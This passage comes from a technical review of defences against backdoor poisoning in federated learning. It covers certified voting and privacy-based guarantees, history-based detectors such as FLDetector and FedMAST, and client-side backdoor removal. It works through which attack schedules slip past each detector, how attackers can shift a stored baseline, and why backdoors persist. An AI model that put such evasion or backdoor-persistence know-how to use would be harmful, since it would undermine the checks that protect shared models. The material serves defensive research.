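The figure is also the maximum over all test records, so it describes the best-protected applicant. A guarantee for everyone would have to use the minimum. Most applicants probably have a radius close to the maximum, because the certified rate averaged 99.66% over attack sizes up to that maximum. But a borderline applicant could have a far smaller radius or none.

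The results are erratic too. Another table in the paper gives 3.59, a radius of about 3,800, instead of 4.38 for the same settings. Training for 80, 100 and 120 rounds gave radii of roughly 730, 24,000 and 1,800. The version without clipping and noise has a radius of 31, although the formula gives zero when there is no noise.

A more serious problem is that CRFL's proof does not obviously apply to this method. In step 1, honest updates cancel because they have the same weights in both runs. In this method, the weights depend on what every client sends, so an attacker can change the weights of honest clients.

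For example, in the round worked by hand in the previous section, the geometric median gives B 58% of the weight and A 21% when only A, B and C take part. When E joins with its poisoned update, B's share falls to 30% and A's rises to 45%, while E gets only 2%. More than half of the resulting shift comes from the change in the honest clients' weights, but the radius formula includes only E's 2%.

Xie, Chen and colleagues had already calculated very large radii in this way for CRFL with the geometric median, so the problem predates the work of Zhou and colleagues. A valid proof would need to bound how much an attacker can alter everyone else's weights. Zhou and colleagues refer to an appendix for their proof, but the preprint has no appendix. Until someone proves such a bound, the large radius is better read as a sign that the method gave the attackers in this test very little weight.

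### Voting among separately trained models

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a simpler approach that assumes nothing about the loss or the attackers' behavior. In the main version, the server sorts clients into groups by hashing their user IDs. A hash function always turns the same ID into the same effectively random number, so each client stays in its group for the whole run. Each group trains its own model using any federated method, and the finished models vote on every prediction.

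A malicious client can affect only its own group's model, so it can change at most one vote, no matter how many rounds it poisons or how large its updates are. Suppose 20 groups vote on a loan application, with 13 for "Charged Off", 5 for "Fully Paid" and 2 for other outcomes. One malicious client could at worst move one vote from "Charged Off" to "Fully Paid", making it 12 to 6. Three could make it 10 to 8, and "Charged Off" would still win. Four could make it 9 to 9, and the result would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

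FLCert breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. If $n_y$ models vote for the winner $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$, the prediction is safe against

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - \mathbb{1}[z < y]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients. The term $\mathbb{1}[z < y]$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, $m^*$ is 4 if "Charged Off" comes first and 3 if "Fully Paid" does. Several malicious clients in the same group still change only one vote.

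FLCert uses clients' identities across rounds, unlike the memoryless rules in the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, but only to keep each client in its group. Rounds with a malicious majority do not weaken FLCert's guarantee, because it holds even if the attacker fully controls every group it has entered.

Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on handwritten digits spread evenly over 1,000 clients and reached a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients. This means that the correct digit led by at least 200 votes for 81% of the test images. With non-IID data, certified accuracy was about 74%. It was similar for images with and without a trigger, since a small trigger rarely changes a clean model's prediction.

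In the same comparison, CRFL's certified accuracy was zero with even one malicious client, because CRFL's guarantee covers only limited changes to an attacker's records, while FLCert's measure allows any change. The zero doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

The drawback of the guarantee is that each model learns from far fewer clients. With 500 groups among 1,000 clients, each group averages only two clients, and the vote was less accurate than a single shared model when there was no attack. Using fewer groups improves accuracy but protects against fewer malicious clients. With 20 groups, even a unanimous vote is safe against only nine or ten of them.

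With only a dozen banks, this trade-off would be extreme. Four groups of three banks could withstand one malicious bank, or two if the tie rule helped, but only when all four models agreed. Twelve groups could withstand more malicious banks, but each bank would then train alone.

Clients need not do more work than usual during training. In the digit experiment, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single shared model. If every client takes part in each of its group's 100 rounds, it does as much work as it would over 1,000 rounds with a one-in-ten chance of selection. After training, however, someone has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

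The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of affected clients, and poisoned data held by honest clients can quickly exceed that limit. If every client has downloaded a few of the poisoned examples that Zhao and colleagues studied, every group's model may contain the backdoor, in which case the vote offers no protection.

### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single participant from a trained model by limiting each participant's influence on the result. This also limits what a malicious participant can achieve. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out how strong a guarantee against poisoning follows from this.

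In each round, the server clips every client's update and adds Gaussian noise to their sum before averaging. This makes the whole training run $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the user level. Changing one user's data in any way can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, plus a small $\delta$. This $\delta$ is a probability and is unrelated to the altered records in CRFL. Every round in which the server uses clients' data adds to $\epsilon$, so the final value covers the whole run. The guarantee holds even if a malicious client sends arbitrary updates in every round, because the server clips every update it receives.

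Let $F_A$ be the model's confidence in its top class, averaged over the randomness of training, and $F_B$ its confidence in the runner-up. The prediction is safe against any number of malicious users below

$$K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^\epsilon - 1) + \delta}{F_B(e^\epsilon - 1) + \delta}$$

Xie, Li and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 200 users, $\epsilon \approx 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$. If the average confidence is 99% for one digit and 1% for the other, $K$ is 3.4 and the prediction is safe against three malicious users. Complete certainty would raise $K$ only to 4.5. These values match the experiment, where the guarantee held for up to about four malicious users out of 200. The model was 97% accurate, but the task was very easy.

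More noise improves this guarantee only up to a point. It lowers $\epsilon$, which raises $K$, but it also makes the model less confident, which lowers $K$. The best value of $\epsilon$ was about 0.63 for the digits and 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds. The guarantee covered fewer malicious users when the data was non-IID, mainly because the models were less confident.

Another of their theorems limits the backdoor directly. The attacker wants the model to have a low loss on triggered inputs that carry the attacker's label. With $k$ malicious users, this loss is at least about $e^{-k\epsilon}$ times its value in a clean model, ignoring a small term for $\delta$. At $\epsilon = 0.63$, three malicious users could cut the average loss by at most 85%. More privacy always improves this bound, but a strong guarantee still requires a small $\epsilon$ or very few attackers.

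Companies that already train with differential privacy would also get some protection against backdoors. Xie, Li and colleagues mention Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri as examples.

However, using the certificate on actual predictions requires training many models, because it applies to confidence averaged over many possible training runs. Xie, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate that average. Each extra model also uses the clients' private data again, so under the standard rule for adding up privacy losses, the total loss for 1,000 models is 1,000 times the loss for one. Training a single model keeps the privacy guarantee but gives only a poor estimate of the average.

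Both FLCert and the privacy-based certificates hold over the whole run without needing to identify malicious clients, but they cannot withstand a large number of attackers. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out that the accuracy guaranteed by provable defences such as FLCert falls to zero at a moderate number of malicious clients, and that an attacker can reach that number by simulating fake phones on a laptop.

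## Judging clients and models by their record over past rounds

A history-based detector has to identify malicious clients, unlike FLCert and the privacy-based certificates. It stores information about each client or global model, predicts what an honest one should look like next, and flags any that differ too much from the prediction. Researchers disagree about which differences matter. Some designs flag clients whose behaviour changes from round to round, while FedMAST (September 2026) flags clients that keep pushing the model in the same direction.

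### Predicting a client's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) assumes that honest updates are predictable. An honest client trains on the same data every time, so its update should change only because the global model has changed. An attacker who makes up updates to suit each round tends to send updates that are inconsistent from one round to the next.

The server stores each client's last update and the recent history of the global model. Let $g_i^t$ be client $i$'s update in round $t$, written as a gradient, and $w_t$ the model it started from. For an honest client, the mean value theorem gives

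$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_i^t$ is the client's Hessian, the matrix that describes how its gradient changes as the parameters change, averaged along the path between the two models. The server cannot compute this matrix without the client's data. Instead, it estimates a single Hessian $\hat H^t$ for all clients with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, from how the global model and the aggregated update changed in recent rounds. It puts $\hat H^t$ into the formula to get a prediction $\hat g_i^t$ and measures the error $d_i^t = \lVert \hat g_i^t - g_i^t \rVert$. A client's suspicion score is its share of all clients' errors, averaged over ten rounds:

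$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=0}^{9} \frac{d_i^{\,t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,t-r}}$$

If the scores form two distinct groups, the server flags the higher one, removes those clients and restarts training without them.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which falls by 0.1 every round, and the estimated Hessian is 0.5. Each client's gradient should then fall by 0.05 per round. Client D's honest gradients would be 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and so on, but it adds 0.30 of poison in rounds 3 and 6. The errors of nine other clients total 0.30 in every round.

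| Round | Server expects | D sends | Error | D's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (attack) | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (attack) | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Each attack produces two errors, because the server bases its next prediction on the poisoned update. Over these six rounds, D's average share is 0.33, compared with about 0.07 for each of the others.

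Now suppose D adds 0.30 in every round from the start. It sends 1.30, 1.25, 1.20 and so on, exactly as the server predicts, so its score is zero even though it pushes the model the wrong way every time. A client that trains normally on a fixed set of poisoned records comes close to this case because its data doesn't change. The server might still detect that the client's gradient changes differently from the shared estimate, but the same is true of an honest client with unusual data.

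In the *FLDetector* experiments, every client took part in every round and detection began in round 50. When attackers poisoned periodically, their scores returned to normal during the pauses, so the server has to act while the attack is still within the ten-round window. *FLDetector* reports that plain averaging could still produce a backdoored model after detection, so the method needs to be combined with a robust aggregation rule.

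Later tests were less favourable to FLDetector. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detection methods in general often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, especially when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to ruin the model.

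### A running average for each client

The server can make a simpler prediction by averaging a client's past updates, as Tabassum and Wu do in *STAR-FL* (2026). For each client it keeps an exponential average of the updates $\Delta_i^t$, in which older updates gradually fade, and compares its direction with that of the latest update:

$$R_i^t = \beta R_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_i^t, \qquad \gamma_i^t = \frac{R_i^t \cdot \Delta_i^t}{\lVert R_i^t \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_i^t \rVert}$$

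Honest clients should have similar, high values of $\gamma$. The server looks for a separate, smaller group and flags it.

This formula has a weakness, because the average already includes the update under test. On a client's first appearance, the update and the average point in the same direction, so $\gamma$ is exactly 1. An attacker can also look more consistent by scaling up its update. With $\beta = 0.9$, a past average of length 1, and a poisoned update at right angles to it, $\gamma$ is 0.11 if the update has length 1 and 0.98 if it has length 50.

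STAR-FL combines this check with two others. One clusters the updates to the model's last layer and flags the group whose members are most alike, using the same reasoning as FoolsGold. The other is Ozdayi and colleagues' rule, which reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree. It is unclear whether the server removes only clients that both of the first two checks flag, as in the paper's text, or clients that either one flags, as in its algorithm, which is much stricter.

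The main tests used 20 clients with IID data and sampled ten per round. The attackers poisoned every third round, which suits a defense that checks for inconsistency. With 30% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77.5% under plain averaging to 4.1%. Main-task accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%.

The memory contributed little to this result. With 10% malicious clients, the ASR was 3.2% for the full method, 4.6% without the check on past updates, and 4.7% with only the sign rule. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures of dogs, the class under attack, so the 1.4-point difference from removing that check amounts to 14 pictures. On pictures of clothing, the sign rule alone did better than the full method, with an ASR of 1.3% against 2.3%.

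Tabassum and Wu also tried attackers who poisoned every round, added noise to their updates and used several triggers. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.3%. Such attackers show little inconsistency to detect, so the other two parts of the defence probably stopped them. Non-IID data were a bigger problem. In the more uneven of two splits, with 30% malicious clients, the ASR rose to 13% and accuracy fell to 43%.

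### Steady drift as the warning sign

FedMAST, which Subramanian, Khan and Islam introduce in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), looks for the opposite pattern. It is partly a response to layer-wise gradient alignment (LGA), an attack that turns each layer of a malicious update towards the direction of honest ones. The malicious updates barely stand out in a single round, but they keep differing from honest ones in the same subtle way over many rounds.

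The server looks for this difference in the singular values of an update's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix acts along its independent directions. It takes two features from each of three stages of the network. One is the largest singular value's share of the total. The other is the entropy, which is higher when the values are more even. The server standardises each feature $x$ against the other clients in the round:

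$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few outliers cannot distort. The score for one appearance is the mean standardised entropy minus the mean standardised share of the largest value:

$$s_{i,t} = \bar z_{\text{entropy}} - \bar z_{\text{top}}$$

A positive score means that the client's update spreads its change more evenly than other updates do. The server keeps the sign and averages over the client's appearances:

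$$D_i \leftarrow 0.7\,D_i + 0.3\,s_{i,t}$$

When a client first appears, the server sets $D_i$ to $s_{i,t}$. Once a client has appeared at least five times, the server flags it if $D_i$ is above 0.5 and above the 85th percentile of all clients with at least five appearances.

The following made-up scores show how this separates drift from noise:

| Appearance | Honest client: score, average | Steady attacker: score, average | Attacker every third time: score, average |
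|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.90 | 0.6, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.7, 0.42 | 0.7, 0.63 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.53 | 0.5, 0.59 | 0.9, 0.27 |
| 4 | −0.9, 0.10 | 0.8, 0.65 | 0, 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.2, 0.13 | 0.6, 0.64 | 0, 0.13 |

The honest client's scores are larger in magnitude, but they change sign and mostly cancel. A server that ignored the signs would rate the honest client as slightly more suspicious than the steady attacker, with a mean absolute score of 0.70 compared with 0.64. The attacker who poisons every third time escapes detection. Even if it continued indefinitely, its average would peak at 0.41.

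Waiting longer does not expose an arbitrarily weak attack because, as with worker momentum, averaging cancels noise only up to a point. With these weights, a steady shift of 0.3 standard deviations grows to about 0.7 and stays there. Also, at most 15% of the eligible clients can exceed the percentile, so if 20 of 100 were malicious, at least five would pass the check.

### The rest of FedMAST and its 200-round tests

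FedMAST also computes 22 other features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change falls in each layer. Three main checks use them:

- The first compares an update with the others in the same round.
- The second looks at four pairs of features, in case an attacker has hidden one by distorting the other. It combines them as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, so two moderate deviations of 2.5 count as 3.5.
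- The third compares the update with a record of previously accepted ones.

The server normally rejects a client that fails two of these three checks, but a drift flag alone is enough for rejection. If the accepted group as a whole is then much further from the historical norm than the rejected group, the server assumes it has kept the wrong clients and selects again. It averages the accepted updates in rounds that look reliable and takes their coordinate-wise median in suspicious ones.

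Subramanian and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, with non-IID data and ten of 100 clients sampled per round. They tested six attacks and compared FedMAST with one or two other defences on each. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean over the last 100 rounds. Where they tested two other defences, the comparison shown is with the better one.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | ASR, other defence | ASR, FedMAST | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
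|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale (disguised model replacement) | 1 | 85.7%, trimmed mean | 2.6% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin (uses parameters honest clients rarely change) | 1 | 94.4%, trimmed mean | 1.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers (poisons only the layers a backdoor needs) | 1 | 100.0%, Multi-Krum | 1.0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| LGA (aligned with honest updates) | 3 | 94.7%, FLAME | 1.6% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
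| Distributed trigger | 4 | 89.5%, FLAME | 0.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed (coordinated clients with decoys) | 3 | 85.3%, FLAME | 1.2% | 0% | 9.8% |

Over the full runs, FedMAST averaged an ASR of 1.5% and a main-task accuracy of 94.8%. With AlignIns, the ASR reached 100% under LGA, although it had stayed below 3% in the AlignIns paper's main tests.

These runs probably began with a model that had some prior training. In the LGA test, accuracy was already 95.7% before the attack started in round 20. Honest updates tend to be smaller and steadier late in training, which makes unusual ones easier to notice.

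Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack against FedMAST. The attacker poisoned the layers the backdoor needed, then disguised the update's length, direction and concentration in those layers. FedMAST rejected every malicious update and kept the ASR at 0.95%, compared with 26.2% for FLAME. However, the attacker did not try to hide spectral drift, and they leave attackers who optimise against the stored drift scores to future work.

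The attack success rate under LGA also rose with the number of malicious clients in each round. It was about 1.2% with one or two, 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five, which is half the sample. With five, it had reached 14.3% by the last round.

### How much of the result comes from memory

The most direct test of memory removed parts of FedMAST and repeated the LGA attack:

| Version | ASR | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
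|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.18% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Without the stored history | 5.70% | 67.5% | 18.2% |
| Spectral score for each round, without its sign | 22.74% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| Without spectral drift | 24.14% | 29.6% | 25.0% |

ASR was 1.18% with accumulated drift and 22.74% with the per-round version, but memory may not explain the whole difference, because the per-round version also discards the sign. The made-up scores above show that discarding the sign can by itself make an honest client look worse than an attacker. A signed score computed afresh in each round would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

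The rejection rates also suggest that the runs differed in length. The full method's 99.67% matches 299 of 300 malicious updates, while the per-round version's 34.57% matches 84 of 243, and no whole number of updates out of 300 gives that rate. The ASR varies between tests of the same setting. For the full method with three malicious clients per round, Subramanian and colleagues report 1.18%, 1.6% and 3.1% in different places, so part of the gap to 5.70% may be chance. The fall in rejected malicious updates from 99.7% to 67.5% is harder to attribute to chance. Memory very likely helps against this attack, but how much is uncertain.

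The drift check seems to matter mainly against LGA, where it flagged 89% of malicious updates and each of the other three checks flagged less than 2%. Under 3DFed, the drift check flagged none and the others flagged all of them. The historical comparison, which uses what normal updates looked like in the past, spared some honest clients. Removing it in the distributed-trigger test left the attack success rate at about 1.1% but raised the share of honest updates rejected from 0% to 9.1%.

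### Which attack schedules pass

FLDetector and STAR-FL treat a client as suspicious if it changes too much, while FedMAST's drift check does so if the client leans in one direction for too long. Each criterion describes some attackers reasonably well, but the two fail against different attack schedules. The table is derived from the formulas for these checks and does not cover the other parts of each defence.

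| Attack schedule | Check for inconsistency | Check for steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| One scaled-up round | FLDetector can catch it if the client has a record; scaling helps the attacker against STAR-FL | Passes, because one appearance is too few |
| The same small poison every round | Passes if the poison is predictable | Caught after five appearances if the drift is strong enough |
| Poison in some rounds and honest updates in others | Caught if the change is large | Often passes, because honest rounds dilute the drift |
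| Many clients that each poison once | Usually passes, because there is little to compare | Passes |

Using both kinds of check would make attacks harder to hide, since intermittent poisoning causes prediction errors and constant poisoning causes drift. Both checks would still miss clients without a record. If ten of 100 clients are sampled at random each round, a client needs about 50 rounds on average to make the five appearances that FedMAST requires.

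### Trust that builds up and runs out

A server can also store its judgment of each client instead of a description of the client's updates. Ali and colleagues take this approach in their adversarially guided stateful defence (AGSD), which they designed for rounds in which most clients are malicious.

The server needs about 50 images of its own. In each round, it averages the updates into a trial model and alters the images slightly so that this model makes mistakes. It then runs every client's model on the altered images. Backdoored models tend to put them all in the attacker's class, and to do so with high confidence. A trust index $\gamma_i$ (unrelated to STAR-FL's $\gamma$) is therefore higher for a client whose model gives varied, less confident answers. The server divides the clients into two clusters, provisionally accepts the one with the higher average index, and updates each client's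 trust history:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i + \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if the server accepts the client's cluster} \\ \phi_i - (1 - \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only clients in the accepted cluster whose $\phi_i$ is above zero contribute to the new model. An honest client in the rejected cluster loses little if its index is close to the highest.

Suppose a malicious client starts with zero trust and behaves honestly for three appearances, with $\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} = 0.9$ each time. Its trust rises to 2.7. It then sends poisoned updates, lands in the rejected cluster, and has a ratio of 0.2 each time. Its trust falls to 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, turning negative only on the fourth attack. If the client instead alternated honest and poisoned updates, it would gain 0.9 and lose 0.8 in each cycle, so its trust would never turn negative. Until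 a client's trust turns negative, only the clustering protects the model.

Ali and colleagues tested attackers who behaved honestly for the first 30 rounds. The attackers' trust index dropped as soon as they began to poison, so the check on the current round caught them while their histories were still good.

Around round 80 of a different run, poisoned updates had a higher trust index than clean ones for several rounds, and the server chose the wrong cluster. It still excluded the malicious clients because their histories were already negative, but it also excluded the honest clients because they were in the other cluster. In another test, 85 of 100 clients were malicious and some rounds had no honest clients. The ASR stayed below 15%, which the researchers attribute to the history.

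With 45 malicious clients among 100, AGSD kept the attack success rate between 2% and 9% on CIFAR-10 under four attacks. But on non-IID data, it can reject so many updates that the model hardly learns. In one uneven split of traffic-sign images, the model's accuracy was 9% with AGSD, compared with 91% with plain averaging.

### Comparing models instead of clients

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the server still sees each new global model and can compare it with earlier ones, as Andreina, Marson and colleagues propose in *BaFFLe* (2020). After each round, ten randomly chosen clients test the new model and the 21 most recently accepted ones on their own data.

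For each class $y$, a client measures two kinds of error: how often the model mistakes an example of $y$ for something else, and how often it mistakes something else for $y$. It then calculates how much each error rate changed from the last accepted model $f$ to the new model $f'$:

$$v_y = \text{err}_y(f) - \text{err}_y(f')$$

Ten classes give 20 such changes. The client compares them with the changes between earlier models, using the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. The client votes against the new model if this factor is higher than its recent average. If at least five of the ten clients vote against it, the server discards the new model and training continues from the previous model.

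The voters don't need examples of the trigger because the method checks for a backdoor's side effects. For example, a backdoor that makes the model classify striped cars as birds may also cause a few more mistakes on ordinary cars or birds.

Andreina and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 five times, with one malicious client trying to replace the model in three of 50 rounds. The voters caught every attempt and rejected 2% to 4% of clean models. A server working alone, which tested models on its own data, also caught every attempt but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The length of the record could determine whether attacks were caught. On handwritten characters, clients missed every attack when they looked back over 10 models and caught every attack when they looked back over 20.

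Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* that a careful attacker can make a poisoned model perform as well as honest ones on validation data. Andreina and colleagues had tested an attacker who tuned its updates on its own data. When the server and clients voted together, they still caught every attempt, apparently because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on others' data.

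The method has not been tested against slow poisoning. It checks for sudden changes between consecutive models, and all the attacks in its experiments replaced the model in a single round. A backdoor that grows a little in every round may never cause a sudden change, and each accepted model becomes part of the standard for judging the next.

Voting also has risks. If ten clients vote, five malicious ones can block every clean model, and six can approve any poisoned one. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, at least five of the ten voters will be malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. Zhang and colleagues also point out that discarding a whole model throws away the honest clients' work, so training takes more rounds.

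### How attackers can poison the record

All these methods use past rounds to define what is normal, so an attacker can try to shift that definition. Suppose a server accepts any value within 0.5 of the previous round's average. Seven honest clients always send 0, and three malicious ones send the highest value it will accept. In the first round they send 0.50, which moves the average to 0.15. They can then send 0.65, then 0.695, and eventually about 0.71. With five malicious clients among ten, the highest accepted value approaches 1.00, twice the original limit, and the honest clients are nearly rejected.

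FedMAST quarantines suspicious rounds to protect its historical baseline. If anything about a round looks suspicious, the server leaves the baseline unchanged, even if it uses some of that round's updates to change the model, so a detected attack cannot change the standard for later rounds. In reliable rounds, the server adds to the baseline only accepted updates whose suspicion scores are no higher than the median.

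Quarantine would not help in the example above, because every malicious value is within the limit when it arrives. It can also leave the record out of date. FedMAST treated 98% of the rounds with malicious clients as suspicious under LGA, and all of them under the distributed attack. A server that built its record during such a run would hardly ever update it, and honest updates might start to look unusual as the model changed. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending one conspicuous update per round.

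The main FedMAST experiments largely avoid these problems by starting with a history from 50 attack-free rounds. Attackers cannot poison this history because the server never changes it. But a real server would have to verify that nobody attacked during those rounds, and it usually can't.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a cold start, in which the server has no history and the attack begins in round 1. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds, and the ASR reached 19.9% and 20.5%. From round 3 onwards it rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates. The test used constrain-and-scale, which the single-round checks mostly catch alone. LGA would be a harder test, because FedMAST detects it using the drift score, which needs five appearances.

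Andreina and colleagues tested a run in which the attacker poisoned rounds 100 and 300, before the defence began in round 530. The early backdoors faded quickly, and the defence missed only one later attempt across two tasks. However, when the defence began, its record of 21 models went back only to about round 510, so it included neither poisoned model. The test therefore shows that old attacks do little harm, but not that the method copes with a poisoned record.

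### Honest clients with a bad record

A server that remembers past rounds can also keep penalizing an honest client for having unusual data. Across the six FedMAST experiments, the server rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five client datasets, which the paper calls partitions. These five made up 6.5% of honest appearances and a third of all wrongful rejections. The rejection rate for the other honest clients was about 10%.

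Subramanian and colleagues found that lopsided data did not explain why some honest clients were rejected so often. In a more strongly non-IID LGA test, five honest clients had 83% of their updates rejected, even though their mix of classes was about as varied as other clients' and no more dominated by a single class. Something else about their updates resembled an attack, and a simple measure of class balance would not have identified these clients in advance.

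The 85th-percentile rule may be part of the reason. If no eligible client is malicious, the top 15% are all honest, and any of them with a drift score above 0.5 gets flagged. A client whose data consistently produce a positive score will then stay flagged round after round.

Overall accuracy hardly reveals the problem, since it fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end of the more strongly non-IID test. If one client were a bank with unusual borrowers, the shared model could learn little from those borrowers' data and still be accurate on average. Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds to each client. This could help the bank, but a threshold based on a client's own past would also fail to catch an attacker who had poisoned its updates in the same way from the beginning.

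## Removing a backdoor during honest clients' local training

History-based defences try to identify malicious clients, and they can do little about a client that appears once and never returns. Client-side defences change how honest clients train, without needing to identify who planted a backdoor. Ordinary local training erases some backdoors but leaves others in place for hundreds of rounds, and client-side defences try to modify the training so that it erases those too.

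### Why a backdoor outlives its attack round

*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the real training run with a hypothetical one in which the malicious clients behaved honestly. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the two global models after round $t$. After the attack ends, both runs use the same clients and data, so they differ only in the model they start from.

In each training step, a client moves the parameters by $-\eta$ times the gradient of its loss. If $\delta$ is small, the gradients in the two runs differ by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the client's Hessian, which measures the curvature of its loss. One step therefore turns $\delta$ into $\delta - \eta H\delta$, or $(I - \eta H)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each of the $K$ sampled clients takes $\tau$ such steps, and the server averages the results. If all clients have equal weight,

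$$\delta_t \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in S_t}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{\tau}\big(I - \eta H_{k,i}\big)\right]\delta_{t-1}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, every honest client has the Hessian $H = \text{diag}(1, 0)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The attack has shifted both parameters by 1, so $\delta$ starts at (1, 1). Each step multiplies the first component by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and the second by 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 1. After 50 steps, the first component is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, but the second is still 1 and would stay at 1 however many more steps the clients took.

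If the Hessian is zero in some direction, honest clients' gradients stay the same however far the model moves that way. For example, a linear model of handwritten digits has a weight for each pixel, and a corner pixel may be black in every honest image. That pixel's weight then has no effect on any honest prediction, so honest training never corrects it. If the attacker's trigger is a white dot at that pixel, the poisoned weight keeps its value.

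Even in a direction that is only nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.01 instead of 0, 95% of the effect would remain after 50 steps. Averaging also slows the decay. If one client in ten has a curvature of 1 in some direction and the other nine have none, 50 local steps remove nearly all of the effect from that client's model, but the effect in the averaged model falls by only about 10% per round.

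Sun, Li and colleagues checked this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. After each of ten attack rounds, they multiplied the attack's effect by the honest clients' Hessians. The result was 3.56 for the first attack, in round 5, which faded quickly. It was between 0 and 0.07 for the other nine, whose effects generally lasted until the next attack. When the malicious clients pushed their effect towards flat directions, some attacks lasted longer. This fits the theory, but the product would also be small if $\delta$ itself were small, and the researchers did not adjust for its length. *Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks*, a 2026 attack paper, starts from the similar idea that a lasting backdoor has to use directions that aggregation leaves stable.

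### What the server can change

Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that server-side defences cannot efficiently remove an attack that has already reached the global model. The attack's decay depends on $H$, which the server cannot calculate without the clients' data. Robust aggregation does not help at this point because all the updates after the attack round are honest, so there is nothing to reject.

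This is a good argument about aggregation rules, but the server has other options. It can add noise to the whole model, as CRFL does, repair the model with its own clean data, or change the server learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher rate, a fixed-pattern backdoor took hold faster but also faded faster once the attack stopped. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

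Under the recurrence, if honest training would multiply a component of $\delta$ by $r$, a server learning rate of $\eta_s$ changes that factor to $1 - \eta_s(1 - r)$. For $r = 0.5$, the factor is 0.95 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.5 at a rate of 1. In a flat direction, $r$ is 1, so the factor is 1 at any server learning rate. The server learning rate therefore affects how quickly a backdoor fades only if honest training already shrinks it.

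### Adding noise in flat directions

FL-WBC, short for "White Blood Cell for Federated Learning", has honest clients add noise to the parameters that their own training hardly corrects. Calculating the full Hessian would take far too much computation, so each client looks at how much its training steps change from one batch of data to the next. For every batch after the first, it does the following:

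1. It draws a random number $\Upsilon$ for each parameter from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.
2. It takes an ordinary training step.
3. For each parameter, it calculates the difference between this step and the previous one.
4. If the size of that difference is at most $\eta|\Upsilon|$, it adds $\eta\Upsilon$ to the parameter. Otherwise it leaves the parameter alone.

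Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the client draws 0.3 for each of two parameters, which gives a limit of 0.003. The first parameter moved by −0.0020 in the previous step and −0.0021 in this one. The difference of 0.0001 is below the limit, so the client adds noise of 0.003. The second parameter moved by −0.010 and then +0.004. The difference of 0.014 is above the limit, so the client adds no noise.

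Comparing gradients from two batches is a rough test for flatness, because a gradient can stay the same when the loss is flat or when the model barely moved between the batches. The method still concentrates the noise on parameters that seem to matter less to honest data, whereas ordinary differential privacy adds noise to all parameters.

The recurrence does not fully explain why the noise should work. In the two-parameter example, adding the same random number to the second parameter in both runs leaves the difference between them at 1. Noise can still break a backdoor by moving parameters away from the values it depends on. But the honest loss is as flat as before, so nothing moves the model back towards the one clean training would have produced.

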